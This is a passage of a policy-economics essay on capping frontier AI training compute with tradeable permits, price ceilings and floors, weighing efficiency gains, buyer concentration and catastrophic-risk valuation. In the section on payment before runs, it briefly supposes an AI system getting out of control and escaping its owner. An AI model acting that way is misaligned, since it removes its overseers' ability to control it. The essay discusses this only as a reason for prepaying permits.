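*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate drawn from 231 language models that developers released between 2012 and 2023. Every 8.4 months, developers needed only half as much pre-training compute to match an earlier result, with a 95% confidence interval running from 4.5 months to 14.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and found that the compute needed fell about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic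 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined the most efficient models to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. It found a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how it combined the trends, and expected 20-fold for the next year.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Effective compute under a constant cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 7 times (3 to 40) |
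| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 36 times (1 to 2,500) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 100 times (4 to 2,500) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 400 times (4 to 40,000) |

The last column assumes the same rate in both years. The estimates partly measure different things. The first covers only pre-training, while MIRI's covers developers catching up with a level someone else has reached, often by training on better data or on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI also warns that labs rarely publish their compute use and that several of the statistical methods rest on doubtful assumptions.

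A constant cap would still slow the frontier. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and would improve by about 0.3 if training compute were held fixed. On that estimate, a constant cap removes a little under half of yearly progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) suggests a bigger effect. Across 809 models, shared algorithmic progress was worth only a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, while the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. The paper attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. But the major developers also cut the compute needed for a fixed, modest score by a factor of 50, so a cap on large runs would restrain the leaders much more than the companies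 following them. The paper's data end in March 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models have since improved without much growth in training compute.

The cap might also slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements raise efficiency more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3\times10^{16}$ FLOP. If that pattern continues, developers who can't train larger models also miss some of the efficiency gain. However, the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute used in a $10^{26}$ FLOP run.

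### Scheduled cuts and the uses of a price floor

A regulator could correct for efficiency gains by lowering the cap on a schedule. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, holding effective compute constant would mean cutting the cap to one thirty-sixth over two years, for instance from $10^{27}$ FLOP to about $2.8\times10^{25}$. If efficiency actually improved tenfold a year, effective compute would still grow 2.8-fold under that schedule. If it improved only twofold a year, effective compute would fall to a ninth of its starting level.

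A regulator that only wants to slow development could lower the cap more gradually. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Combined with sixfold annual efficiency gains, this makes effective compute grow thirtyfold. With the same efficiency gains, halving the cap each year would reduce that growth to threefold.

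Annual cuts to the cap conflict with a fixed price ceiling. If willingness to pay doubles and the cap halves each year, the permit price quadruples annually, assuming that a 1% higher price reduces use by 1%. The price would reach a ceiling set at three times today's level in less than ten months, and the regulator would then have to sell extra permits, restoring compute it had just removed.

Scheduled cuts have another limit, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, developers can eventually use clusters too small for a government to monitor. Barnett thinks a government that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research as well.

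A price floor looks like it might make these cuts automatically, by withdrawing permits when better algorithms make compute less scarce. Whether it does depends on how users respond. Suppose each FLOP now does the work of $A$ old ones, and let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which use of effective compute rises when its price falls by 1%. With the cap unchanged, the price that users will pay for a FLOP is multiplied by

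$$
A^{\,1-1/\varepsilon}
$$

Each FLOP is more useful, but there is also more effective compute, so each unit of effective compute is worth less. If $A$ is 6 and $\varepsilon$ is one half, the second effect is larger and the price per FLOP falls to a sixth of its old level. With the floor at half the old price, the regulator would withdraw permits until 58% remained, and effective compute would grow 3.5-fold instead of sixfold.

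Even a floor equal to the old price would let effective compute grow 2.4-fold, because better algorithms lower the price of effective compute when the price per FLOP stays constant. To prevent any growth, the floor would have to rise as fast as algorithms improve, and a regulator that knew that rate could have scheduled the right cuts to the cap instead.

If $\varepsilon$ is 2, the same improvement multiplies the price per FLOP by 2.4, so the floor has no effect. The price reaches a ceiling set at three times today's level in about 15 months, even if demand doesn't grow for any other reason. The regulator then starts selling extra permits, at a time when each permit has become much more powerful.

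Recent prices suggest this second case. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, with algorithms responsible for about threefold. Yet chip rents rose sharply in early 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand to coding agents and other systems that run in many steps. These new uses may have increased demand at any given price, so the figures don't determine $\varepsilon$, but they give little support to a plan that relies on the floor.

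A floor would be more useful in a slump. If demand for permits fell as steeply as chip rents did between 2023 and 2025, the regulator could withhold and cancel permits, which would permanently tighten the cap. The floor would also keep a minimum charge on large training runs while chips were idle and cheap to rent. A minimum auction price would be enough to do both.

### A few buyers with a great deal of money

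Renting the chips for a large run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would cost roughly $1.6 billion, which can be compared with a ceiling charge. This assumes that an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour and carries out $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, or 40% of a nominal $10^{15}$. At that speed, the run takes about 690 million chip-hours, or 290,000 chips for 100 days.

Suppose permits sell for 50 cents per H100-hour and the ceiling is $1.50. Buying the whole run at the ceiling would cost another $1 billion and make the run about 64% more expensive, but that is only about 1% of the annual budget of a company that spends $100 billion a year on data centres. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion in March 2026, so the charge would have equalled about two weeks of revenue. A developer that expected the finished model to be worth $10 billion would give up the run only if the charge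 exceeded $12 an hour.

One run of this size could also exhaust a limited reserve. If the cap were 10 billion H100-hours a year and the reserve held another 5%, the reserve would contain 500 million permits, fewer than the run needs. The developer could buy them all for $750 million, leaving its rivals in a market with no price ceiling. That might be worth the money even if the developer didn't need all the permits. A safety valve would prevent this because it can't run out, but it would let compute use exceed the cap by more.

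A large buyer may want to pay the ceiling price when permits are selling for less. In *Unintended Consequences of Price Controls*, Stocking (2010) pointed out that a firm can do this to bring new permits into the market and lower the price of the others it has to buy.

Suppose the regulator auctions 100 permits, which would sell for 50 each, and offers more at a ceiling of 60. Each permit bought at the ceiling lowers the auction price by 1. A developer that needs 50 permits would normally pay 2,500. If it buys one of them at the ceiling instead, it pays 10 more for that permit but saves 1 on each of the other 49. Its cheapest option is to buy 20 at the ceiling, which lowers the auction price to 30. It then pays 1,200 for those 20 and 900 for the other 30, or 2,100 in total. Total use rises to 120 units although the market price never reached the ceiling, and the regulator earns 4,200 instead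 of 5,000. This matches Stocking's warning that price controls could both lower revenue and raise emissions.

A developer that needs only five permits has no such opportunity, because it would lose 10 on the extra permit and save less than 5. The problem therefore comes from concentration, and frontier AI is highly concentrated. A regulator could refuse to sell extra permits until the market price reached the ceiling, but a large buyer might briefly bid the price up to get them. Limiting each company's share of the extra permits would help more, as long as the regulator counted affiliated companies together.

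### What happens to spending on safety

Developers use compute for safety as well as for performance, and a permit price raises the cost of both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the choice. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. In the main version, each developer can independently cause a disaster that costs everyone. Performance is $p=BX_p^{\beta}$, and the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

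$$
s=A X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}=\frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\,X_s^{\alpha}X_p^{-\theta\beta}
$$

$A$ and $B$ measure how productive a developer is at safety and performance (this $A$ is unrelated to the algorithmic gain above). The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and $\theta$ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

With identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if $\theta>\alpha/\beta$. This is because halving both uses of compute multiplies a developer's odds $s$ by $0.5^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If $\theta$ is 1.5, the chance falls to 8.5%, because the weaker system is easier to make safe. If $\theta$ is 0.5, it rises to 11.7%, because the loss of safety work matters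 more.

When demand is high, a price ceiling makes compute cheaper than a hard cap would. If $\theta$ is large, the ceiling therefore raises risk by reducing safety as well as by allowing more compute. If $\theta$ is small, better safety offsets some of the harm from the overshoot. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate $\theta$, so we can't tell from their model which case applies.

A regulator might avoid the problem by requiring permits only for performance work, since cutting $X_p$ alone improves the odds in the formula whenever $\theta$ is above zero. But developers would then have a reason to relabel performance research as safety research, and much of the work that makes a model reliable counts as both.

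The regulator could also charge developers different prices, as Christoph's risk multipliers do in effect. In the model, a big enough discount for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can be careful without losing its lead. A small discount can make a disaster more likely, because the rivals may neglect safety to stay in the race. This can happen even when the discount goes to the more cautious developer, if it is only modestly more cautious. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are probably much better.

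These results come from solving the model numerically for many sets of parameters, not from proofs. The model covers a single period, in which compute is the only input and developers can't enter or leave the race.

### Why payment has to come before the run

In carbon markets, firms hand in permits after they have emitted. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* explains why a similar delay would be dangerous for AI. He was responding to a proposal to tax each request to a language model to discourage people from running models in unsupervised loops. He objected that if an AI system got out of control, the tax authority would discover the unpaid tax long after the damage was done. The authority also couldn't easily see a company's internal use, or collect from a system that had escaped its owner.

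The objection applies to a compute cap that collects permits at the end of the year, after the developer has trained the model. A fine or a make-good rule can reduce the developer's compute the following year, but it can't eliminate the model. Barnett notes that outsiders can hardly verify that a developer has deleted every copy, and that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

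A developer should therefore have to hand in permits before a large run starts. The data centre's operator could refuse to start the run without enough permits and stop it once they are used up. The developer could then buy more or accept a smaller model, and the regulator could refund any permits left over. Paying in advance wouldn't be unusual in the industry, since SemiAnalysis' prices for H100 contracts of three months or longer already assume a 25% prepayment. Collecting permits early would also give the regulator time to check whether extra sales were about to exceed what it expected. However, the rule depends on finding the chips, so it wouldn't cover runs in data centres that a government doesn't know about.

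Mowshowitz prefers a tax on training runs to one on use, because large runs are easier to detect and a tax on each request would push developers towards fewer, more powerful models. He wants the tax to rise more than proportionally with the size of the run. An ordinary ceiling charge is proportional to compute, so ten runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP cost the same as one of $10^{27}$. The regulator could require permits in proportion to the size of the run raised to the power 1.5, so that a run ten times as large would need about 32 times as many. Developers would then try to present one large run as several small ones, so the regulator would have to count a model's whole training history as a single run.

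## Is any price for exceeding the cap acceptable when the harm may be catastrophic?

Selling compute beyond the cap can make sense even when the harm may be catastrophic, if the price is at least as high as the expected damage. But plausible estimates of that damage differ by a factor of thousands, and when harm rises steeply with compute, setting the price too low causes far greater losses than setting it too high.

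### Steep harm in the three-case example

In the original three-case example, each unit of compute did 1 more of harm than the unit before. Suppose that marginal harm is instead

$$50+9(x-50)$$

The fiftieth unit still causes 50 of harm, but the sixtieth now causes 140. In the high case, where marginal value is $120-x$, marginal value equals marginal harm at 52 units and a price of 68.

A hard cap of 50 loses 20 in this case, because developers go without two units that would each have been worth about 10 more than the harm they did. A price ceiling of 60 loses 320. Developers buy ten extra units, which produce 650 of value and do 950 of harm. That is a net loss of 300, whereas the best policy would have gained 20.

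A ceiling of 68 would lose nothing. But a ceiling helps only between 66 and 70, because any ceiling below 66 is worse than a hard cap, and at 70 or above nobody buys extra permits. In the original example, a ceiling helped anywhere between 50 and 70.

| Rise in marginal harm per unit | Best total in the high case | Right ceiling | Loss under a hard cap of 50 | Loss with a ceiling of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
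| 1 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 52 | 68 | 20 | 320 |
| 99 | 50.2 | 69.8 | 2 | 4,802 |

A perfect ceiling could save at most the loss under a hard cap. This loss shrinks as harm gets steeper, while the loss from a low ceiling grows. A regulator that is unsure about the right ceiling should therefore choose a high one. Mistakes about the floor are less worrying. In the low case, the best total is 48 units and the right floor is 32, so the old floor of 40 would withdraw ten units instead of two, which wastes useful compute but adds no danger.

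### The break-even ceiling

Let $V$ be the loss from a catastrophe, in money, and let $q$ be the amount by which one more unit of compute raises its probability. The expected harm from that unit is $qV$. If the unit is worth $w$ to a developer, society gains from the sale when $w$ is greater than $qV$, and the developer buys when $w$ is greater than the ceiling price $p$. The two conditions are the same if

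$$p=qV$$

The break-even ceiling is a price on each unit of compute over the cap. If a unit also does ordinary damage, for instance by helping criminals, the regulator adds that damage to the price. The payment only screens out uses of compute that are worth less than the risk they create. It doesn't compensate anyone for a catastrophe, because the people killed couldn't use the money.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output, and each $10^{27}$ FLOP raises its probability by one in 10,000. The break-even ceiling is then $10 billion per $10^{27}$ FLOP. Renting the chips for a run of that size costs roughly $1.6 billion, so paying the ceiling price on the whole run would make it about seven times as expensive.

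Both inputs are very uncertain. One hundred trillion dollars is low for a catastrophe that kills most people. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, without counting people abroad or future generations. The break-even ceiling then rises to $340 billion, or $1,000 for each American exposed to the one-in-10,000 risk.

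That figure is in line with what people pay to avoid other dangers. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

| Loss from a catastrophe | $q$ = 0.000001 | $q$ = 0.0001 | $q$ = 0.01 |
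|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $10 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| $3,400 trillion | $3.4 billion | $340 billion | $34 trillion |

The probability is even harder to estimate than the loss. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project to limit the existential risk each company may create, for example to 1% a month. A company with 10 million H100s would use about $10^{28}$ FLOP a month, so at that limit each $10^{27}$ FLOP would add 0.001 to the probability of catastrophe on average. Even if the loss were only $100 trillion, the break-even ceiling would be $100 billion. Gan also uses the project's example of a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly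 everything. If the same company doubled its compute every six months, the average would again be about 0.001 per $10^{27}$ FLOP. The project offered these judgements as illustrations, and the average risk per unit of compute can differ a lot from the risk added by the last unit.

The regulator also has to count how much a sale changes the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, which may differ from the risk of the training run itself. Gan separates the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of using it, which builds up month by month. Safety research reduces both. Suppose that training a certain model would carry a 1% risk today but, thanks to safety research, only 0.5% a year from now. If someone will train it next year anyway, selling the compute today adds half a percentage point, plus the risk from an extra year of use. If nobody would ever train it without the sale, the sale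 adds at least the full 1%.

### A threshold at an unknown point

People who fear a catastrophe often have in mind a threshold of compute beyond which disaster becomes certain or very likely. If the regulator knew where the threshold was, it would want a hard cap just below it, but usually it can only assign probabilities to where the threshold might be.

Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 50 and 100 units of compute, crossing it causes 3,000 in harm, and there is no other harm from compute. The expected harm of each unit is then 3,000 times the probability that this unit crosses the threshold.

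| Units | Chance that the threshold lies here | Expected harm per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 10% | 30 |
| 60 to 70 | 20% | 60 |
| 70 to 80 | 40% | 120 |
| 80 to 90 | 20% | 60 |
| 90 to 100 | 10% | 30 |

Marginal harm rises until total use reaches the threshold's most likely position. It then falls, because use has probably crossed the threshold already and a further unit can't cross it again. This violates the Roberts–Spence scheme's condition that marginal harm rises with quantity. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, marginal harm would be a constant 60, and a plain tax would be the right policy.

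In the high case, the best total is 60 units, with a price ceiling of 60 and a 10% chance of disaster. But a regulator that considered only the first units beyond the cap would set the ceiling at 30. Developers would then use 90 units, with a 90% chance of disaster. So the regulator has to consider how much compute developers would use at the ceiling price, as well as the risk at the cap.

Even the right ceiling fails if demand is higher than the regulator thought possible. If marginal value were $150-x$, developers would also reach 90 units under a ceiling of 60. That is worse than stopping at 70, because the last 20 units add 1,400 of value but 1,800 of expected harm. A single price can't stop developers in the dangerous middle of the range, because the regulator keeps selling at 60 while the expected harm of each unit rises to 120.

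Past use gives some information about the threshold. If a disaster would be obvious at once, and developers used 60 units last year without one, the threshold was above 60 last year. But if algorithms have since become six times as efficient, 10 units now do the work of last year's 60, so last year's safe total is little evidence that using more than 10 is safe now.

### Pizer's study of climate catastrophes

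Pizer's earlier simulations favoured a tax over a cap, but he had assumed that climate damage rises gradually. In *Climate Change Catastrophes* (2003), he tested whether a catastrophe would reverse that result, again using a modified version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. His version has 13 uncertain parameters, random shocks to economic growth and more than 1,000 possible states of the world.

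The share of yearly output lost at $T$ degrees of warming is

$$\frac{D}{1+D},\qquad D=0.013\left(\frac{T}{3}\right)^{d}$$

The exponent $d$ determines how suddenly the damage arrives. Pizer set it to 2 in his earlier work and used values up to 12 here.

| Warming | Output lost if $d$ = 2 | If $d$ = 6 | If $d$ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 4°C | 2.3% | 6.8% | 29% |
| 6°C | 4.9% | 45% | 98% |

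Pizer looked for the best tax and the best cap that could be fixed in advance for 2010 to 2060. He assumed that after 2060 the world would cut emissions to 6 billion tonnes of carbon a year at no cost. Without this assumption, events in the distant future would have dominated the comparison.

With gradual damage ($d$ = 2), the best tax gained $138 billion and the best cap only $20 billion. With catastrophic damage ($d$ = 12), each policy gained more than $34 trillion, and the cap gained over $600 billion more than the tax, a difference of less than 2% of the gain. Both policies were also much stricter than with gradual damage. The tax started at $35 per tonne of carbon instead of $8 and rose to more than $500. The cap fell from 10 billion tonnes a year to less than 8 billion, instead of growing to nearly 34 billion.

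The tax did better than the cap until $d$ reached 6, the value at which six degrees of warming would destroy almost half of output. Above that the cap did better, but never by more than 10%. That 10% limit holds only when damage is steep, although people sometimes summarise the study as finding that the two policies never differ by more. When damage is gradual, the tax gains nearly seven times as much as the cap.

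Pizer gives two explanations for the small difference. First, preventing a catastrophe is worth so much that any policy that prevents it captures nearly all of the gain. Second, a cap on emissions doesn't directly control temperature. Depending on the state of the world, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by 1.5°C to 4.4°C, and 50% to 78% of emissions remain in the air. To be safe in the worst state, a cap has to be stricter than necessary in most others, and a strict tax has the same main drawback.

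He left out uncertainty about where the catastrophe begins because it would have favoured the tax. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range of temperatures, expected damage rises gradually again, as it does in the 50-to-100-unit example.

### Whether Pizer's result carries over to AI

The point about indirect control applies even more strongly to compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports a global limit but calls compute an indirect proxy for risk. In Pizer's model, the link between carbon dioxide and warming is uncertain by a factor of three, while estimates of algorithmic progress range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement in a single year. A hard cap on compute therefore can't guarantee that developers stay below a dangerous level of capability, which weakens the main argument for preferring a cap to a price.

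*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute may still be the only tenable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well. A regulator with better tests could limit danger directly. Gan models such a limit by combining a monthly risk ceiling close to 1% with a promise that no level of capability arrives more than a year late. Without extra safety work, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 of the company's 30 months even if it put all its compute into safety. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, it would take 34 months, and the company would have to exceed the risk ceiling or deliver late. A limit on danger therefore leaves timing uncertain, much as fixing one outcome leaves another uncertain in Weitzman's comparison of taxes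 and caps.

Pizer's other explanation is weaker for AI, because it requires the tax to prevent the catastrophe. He could always find such a tax because his model has a finite number of states, but he acknowledged that this might be impossible in reality. Emitters also respond to a carbon price one power plant at a time, and no single plant determines whether a climate catastrophe happens. If one very large training run could cause a catastrophe, the price would have to deter every developer able to afford such a run. A regulator would need to know the most that any of them would pay, and a developer expecting to dominate a new industry might pay an enormous sum.

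If one policy left the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe just one percentage point higher than the other, the expected loss would be $1 trillion greater. Pizer's advice is that adopting some policy matters more than choosing the best instrument. This seems right for AI too, but only if both options are strict, because he compares the best possible tax with the best possible cap. A ceiling of 60 in the steep version of the three-case example is neither, and it is worse than a cap with no ceiling.

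He didn't test a hybrid. The best hybrid would have done at least as well as the better of his two policies, but with damage as steep as in his catastrophic version, it might not have done much better.

### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

The break-even ceiling can be calculated only if the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss from some dangers may not be finite.

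The expected loss from an endless series of possible disasters can be finite or infinite, depending on how fast their probabilities fall as the losses grow. Suppose each disaster causes ten times the loss of the one before. If each is also 100 times less likely than the one before, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

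Weitzman showed that a fat tail can arise from ordinary ignorance. Let $C$ be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and suppose that its logarithm follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. An extra dollar is worth more to people who are poor, and economists commonly take its value to be proportional to $C^{-\eta}$, with $\eta$ around 2. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then proportional to

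$$E[C^{-\eta}]=e^{-\eta\mu+\eta^2s^2/2}$$

which is finite as long as $s$ is known. But if people have to estimate $s$ from a limited number of past observations, they can't rule out that it is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible values of $s$ turns the bell curve into a similar curve with fatter tails. The probability of a collapse in consumption then falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, and the average becomes infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. More data make the middle of the curve more accurate, but no finite amount of data removes the problem.

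He didn't think anyone would pay an infinite amount to avoid a disaster, so he made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid extinction. If they value a life at 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and an extra dollar at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. If they value the survival of civilisation at 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is 0.1% and an extra dollar is worth about a million times as much. A one-in-100,000 chance of falling to the minimum adds 0.1 to the average value of an extra dollar in the first case and 10 in the second, compared with 1 for an ordinary year. The answer therefore depends on how much people value survival, which nobody can estimate well.

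Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of comparable nightmare scenarios, though he thought climate change was the most worrying. He was less concerned about asteroids, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. He also worried less about genetically modified crops escaping into the wild, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and few of the survivors resemble farm crops. Neither reassurance applies to AI that is more capable than people, because there is no record of earlier cases and no long natural experiment from which to infer a safe limit.

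Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem needs conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. In a longer draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) pointed out that the theorem requires the value of an extra dollar to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society with those preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of a collision were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Real societies accept very small risks of destruction when prevention is ruinously expensive.

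Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is fat enough. He examined economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that their frequency fell so quickly with severity that the theorem would need $\eta$ to be at least about 4, which is higher than most economists think plausible. For climate change, he used ice-core records to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and with any such limit the result is no longer infinite.

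This historical evidence is less reassuring for AI. The countries in Nordhaus's data all survived, so the data can't show how likely extinction is. AI also has no equivalent of the ice cores. If the loss from extinction is finite, it sets an upper limit on the harm, but that limit could be $100 trillion or many thousands of trillions.

His most useful objection for a compute cap is that the theorem doesn't include any policy. The worst outcomes can dominate expected welfare without affecting which decision is best. If nobody could stop the largest asteroids, they would be irrelevant to how much to spend on asteroid defence. The regulator therefore needs to know how much selling extra compute would change the probability of a catastrophe. If another country would build the same dangerous system in the same month, refusing the sale would prevent very little.

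Weitzman had already answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity, but said the result depends on where one cuts. He added that Nordhaus's own conclusions relied on a mild damage curve that economists had chosen largely out of habit. If the curve rose faster at high temperatures, the same model would imply much deeper cuts in emissions. He still wanted economists to do cost-benefit analysis, as long as they showed how fragile its results were.

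Dethier suggests that the two men disagreed less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities a government should consider. The break-even ceiling also depends on this choice. With the same probability of 0.0001, a regulator that considers only losses up to $100 trillion sets the ceiling at $10 billion, while one that includes the deaths of all Americans sets it at $340 billion.

There is a case for using ordinary valuations of life even when the harm may be catastrophic. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think arguments from the vast number of future people go too far, because such arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which a democratic government can't impose. A ceiling in the hundreds of billions can be justified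 without appealing to the number of future people.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The break-even formula compares selling now with never selling. When the harm is permanent, the regulator should also consider waiting.

Suppose ten extra units would produce 650 of value if developers used them this year, or 600 if they used them next year. There is a 5% chance that using them causes an irreversible loss of 10,000. Selling now has an expected gain of 150, which is the 650 of value minus an expected loss of 500. If a year of research would reveal for certain whether the units are dangerous, waiting has an expected gain of 570, because the regulator would sell only if they were safe. If the research would detect only half of the dangerous cases, the expected gain from waiting is 335. In both cases waiting is better, even though selling now passes the break-even test. If the research would detect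 nothing, the expected gain from waiting falls to 100, and the regulator should sell now.

So irreversible harm justifies a higher ceiling to the extent that the regulator expects to learn something. Gan similarly argues that slowing AI in general is valuable only if safety research turns the extra time into protection, and that nobody has measured how well it does that. Waiting also has risks. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up.

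Weitzman noted that ozone and sulphur dioxide leave the air quickly enough for a regulator to correct its mistakes, but that roughly 35% of emitted carbon dioxide remains after a century and 20% after 1,000 years. He thought people who relied on later corrections to the climate were acting more on faith than on evidence. A trained model is similar in that copies of it may survive.

### Why a high permit price may be a warning

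A ceiling can let in harmful units when the news that raises demand also raises the danger, as in the original three-case example. In 1996, Robert Stavins examined how such correlations affect the choice between taxes and caps. In the steep version of the example, even the right ceiling of 68 loses 20 if the breakthrough that causes the high case also adds 20 to the harm of every unit.

The regulator should base the ceiling on how dangerous compute would be in the years when the price reaches it. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that makes AI both more useful and more dangerous, and a separate 10% chance of a harmless boom in demand. The breakthrough always pushes the permit price to the ceiling, while the boom does so half the time. When the price reaches the ceiling, there is a two in three chance that a breakthrough caused it.

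Now suppose that $10^{27}$ FLOP adds 0.0001 to the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe in a normal year, but 0.001 after a breakthrough. The break-even ceiling is $19 billion if the expected harm is averaged over all years, but $70 billion if it is averaged only over years when the price reaches the ceiling. If a ceiling that high deterred every buyer in booms without a breakthrough, sales would occur only after breakthroughs, and the break-even ceiling would be $100 billion.

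High demand for compute could be a sign of safety, since customers may want more of it because developers have made their models more reliable. But a system that can do AI research is valuable for much the same reasons that it is dangerous, so the largest increases in demand seem more likely to come with greater danger.

The developers that buy at the ceiling may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A developer that thinks its next model could destroy its own business will pay less for compute than one that thinks the risk is negligible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, another paper by Gan (2026), cites research by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about risk. A price ceiling has the same weakness, because the regulator can't tell whether a high bid reflects a valuable project or an overconfident bidder.

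### Why an infinite loss proves too much

Treating the loss as infinite would rule out every sale, but it would also rule out the compute under the cap, because an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. The same reasoning would forbid a hard cap if there were any chance that the cap itself caused a catastrophe, for instance by letting a reckless rival take the lead. Weitzman worried that his principle might "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and he asked how to compare the fat tail of climate risk with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as geoengineering.

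A regulator that permits some compute is acting as if the loss from a catastrophe were finite. Suppose the last $10^{27}$ FLOP under the cap is worth $2 billion to its user and adds 0.0001 to the probability of a catastrophe. Allowing it makes sense only if the loss is at most $20 trillion. If another $10^{27}$ FLOP would add the same probability, refusing to sell it for $10 billion makes sense only if the loss is at least $100 trillion. The two decisions are consistent only if the next $10^{27}$ FLOP above the cap adds at least five times as much risk as the last $10^{27}$ under it.

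Such a jump in risk is possible. Tests might show that runs above a certain size produce a dangerous ability. An international agreement could also create a jump exactly at the cap, if other countries treated any excess as a breach and resumed the race. Without a reason of this kind, a jump at the number negotiators chose would be a coincidence. Better algorithms would also keep changing the dangerous level while the cap stayed fixed.

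Revenue is a weaker argument for selling permission to exceed the cap, because the government could fund safety research from permit auctions or ordinary taxes without allowing the extra compute. Total risk would still fall if the government received $10 billion for $10^{27}$ FLOP and spent it on safety research that lowered the probability of a catastrophe by more than 0.0001. Gan's second paper suggests that safety work can be very effective. In its main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

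A finite loss can still justify a high price for extra compute. A price ceiling higher than anyone would pay works as a hard cap, as a ceiling of 70 or more does in the three-case example. A developer that expects a $10^{27}$ FLOP model to earn $10 billion has at most $8.4 billion left for permits after renting the chips, so it would not buy permits for the whole run at a ceiling of $10 billion. At a ceiling of $340 billion, the charge would be more than 13 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in March 2026.

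A very high price ceiling then differs from a hard cap only in that it allows the run if a buyer will pay $340 billion. Such a buyer might be a government or a company that expected the run to give it control over much of the economy. But its willingness to pay that much would suggest that the run was far more powerful, and probably more dangerous, than the regulator assumed when it set the price.

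## What lies between a cap that can be bought out and a cap that may be abandoned?

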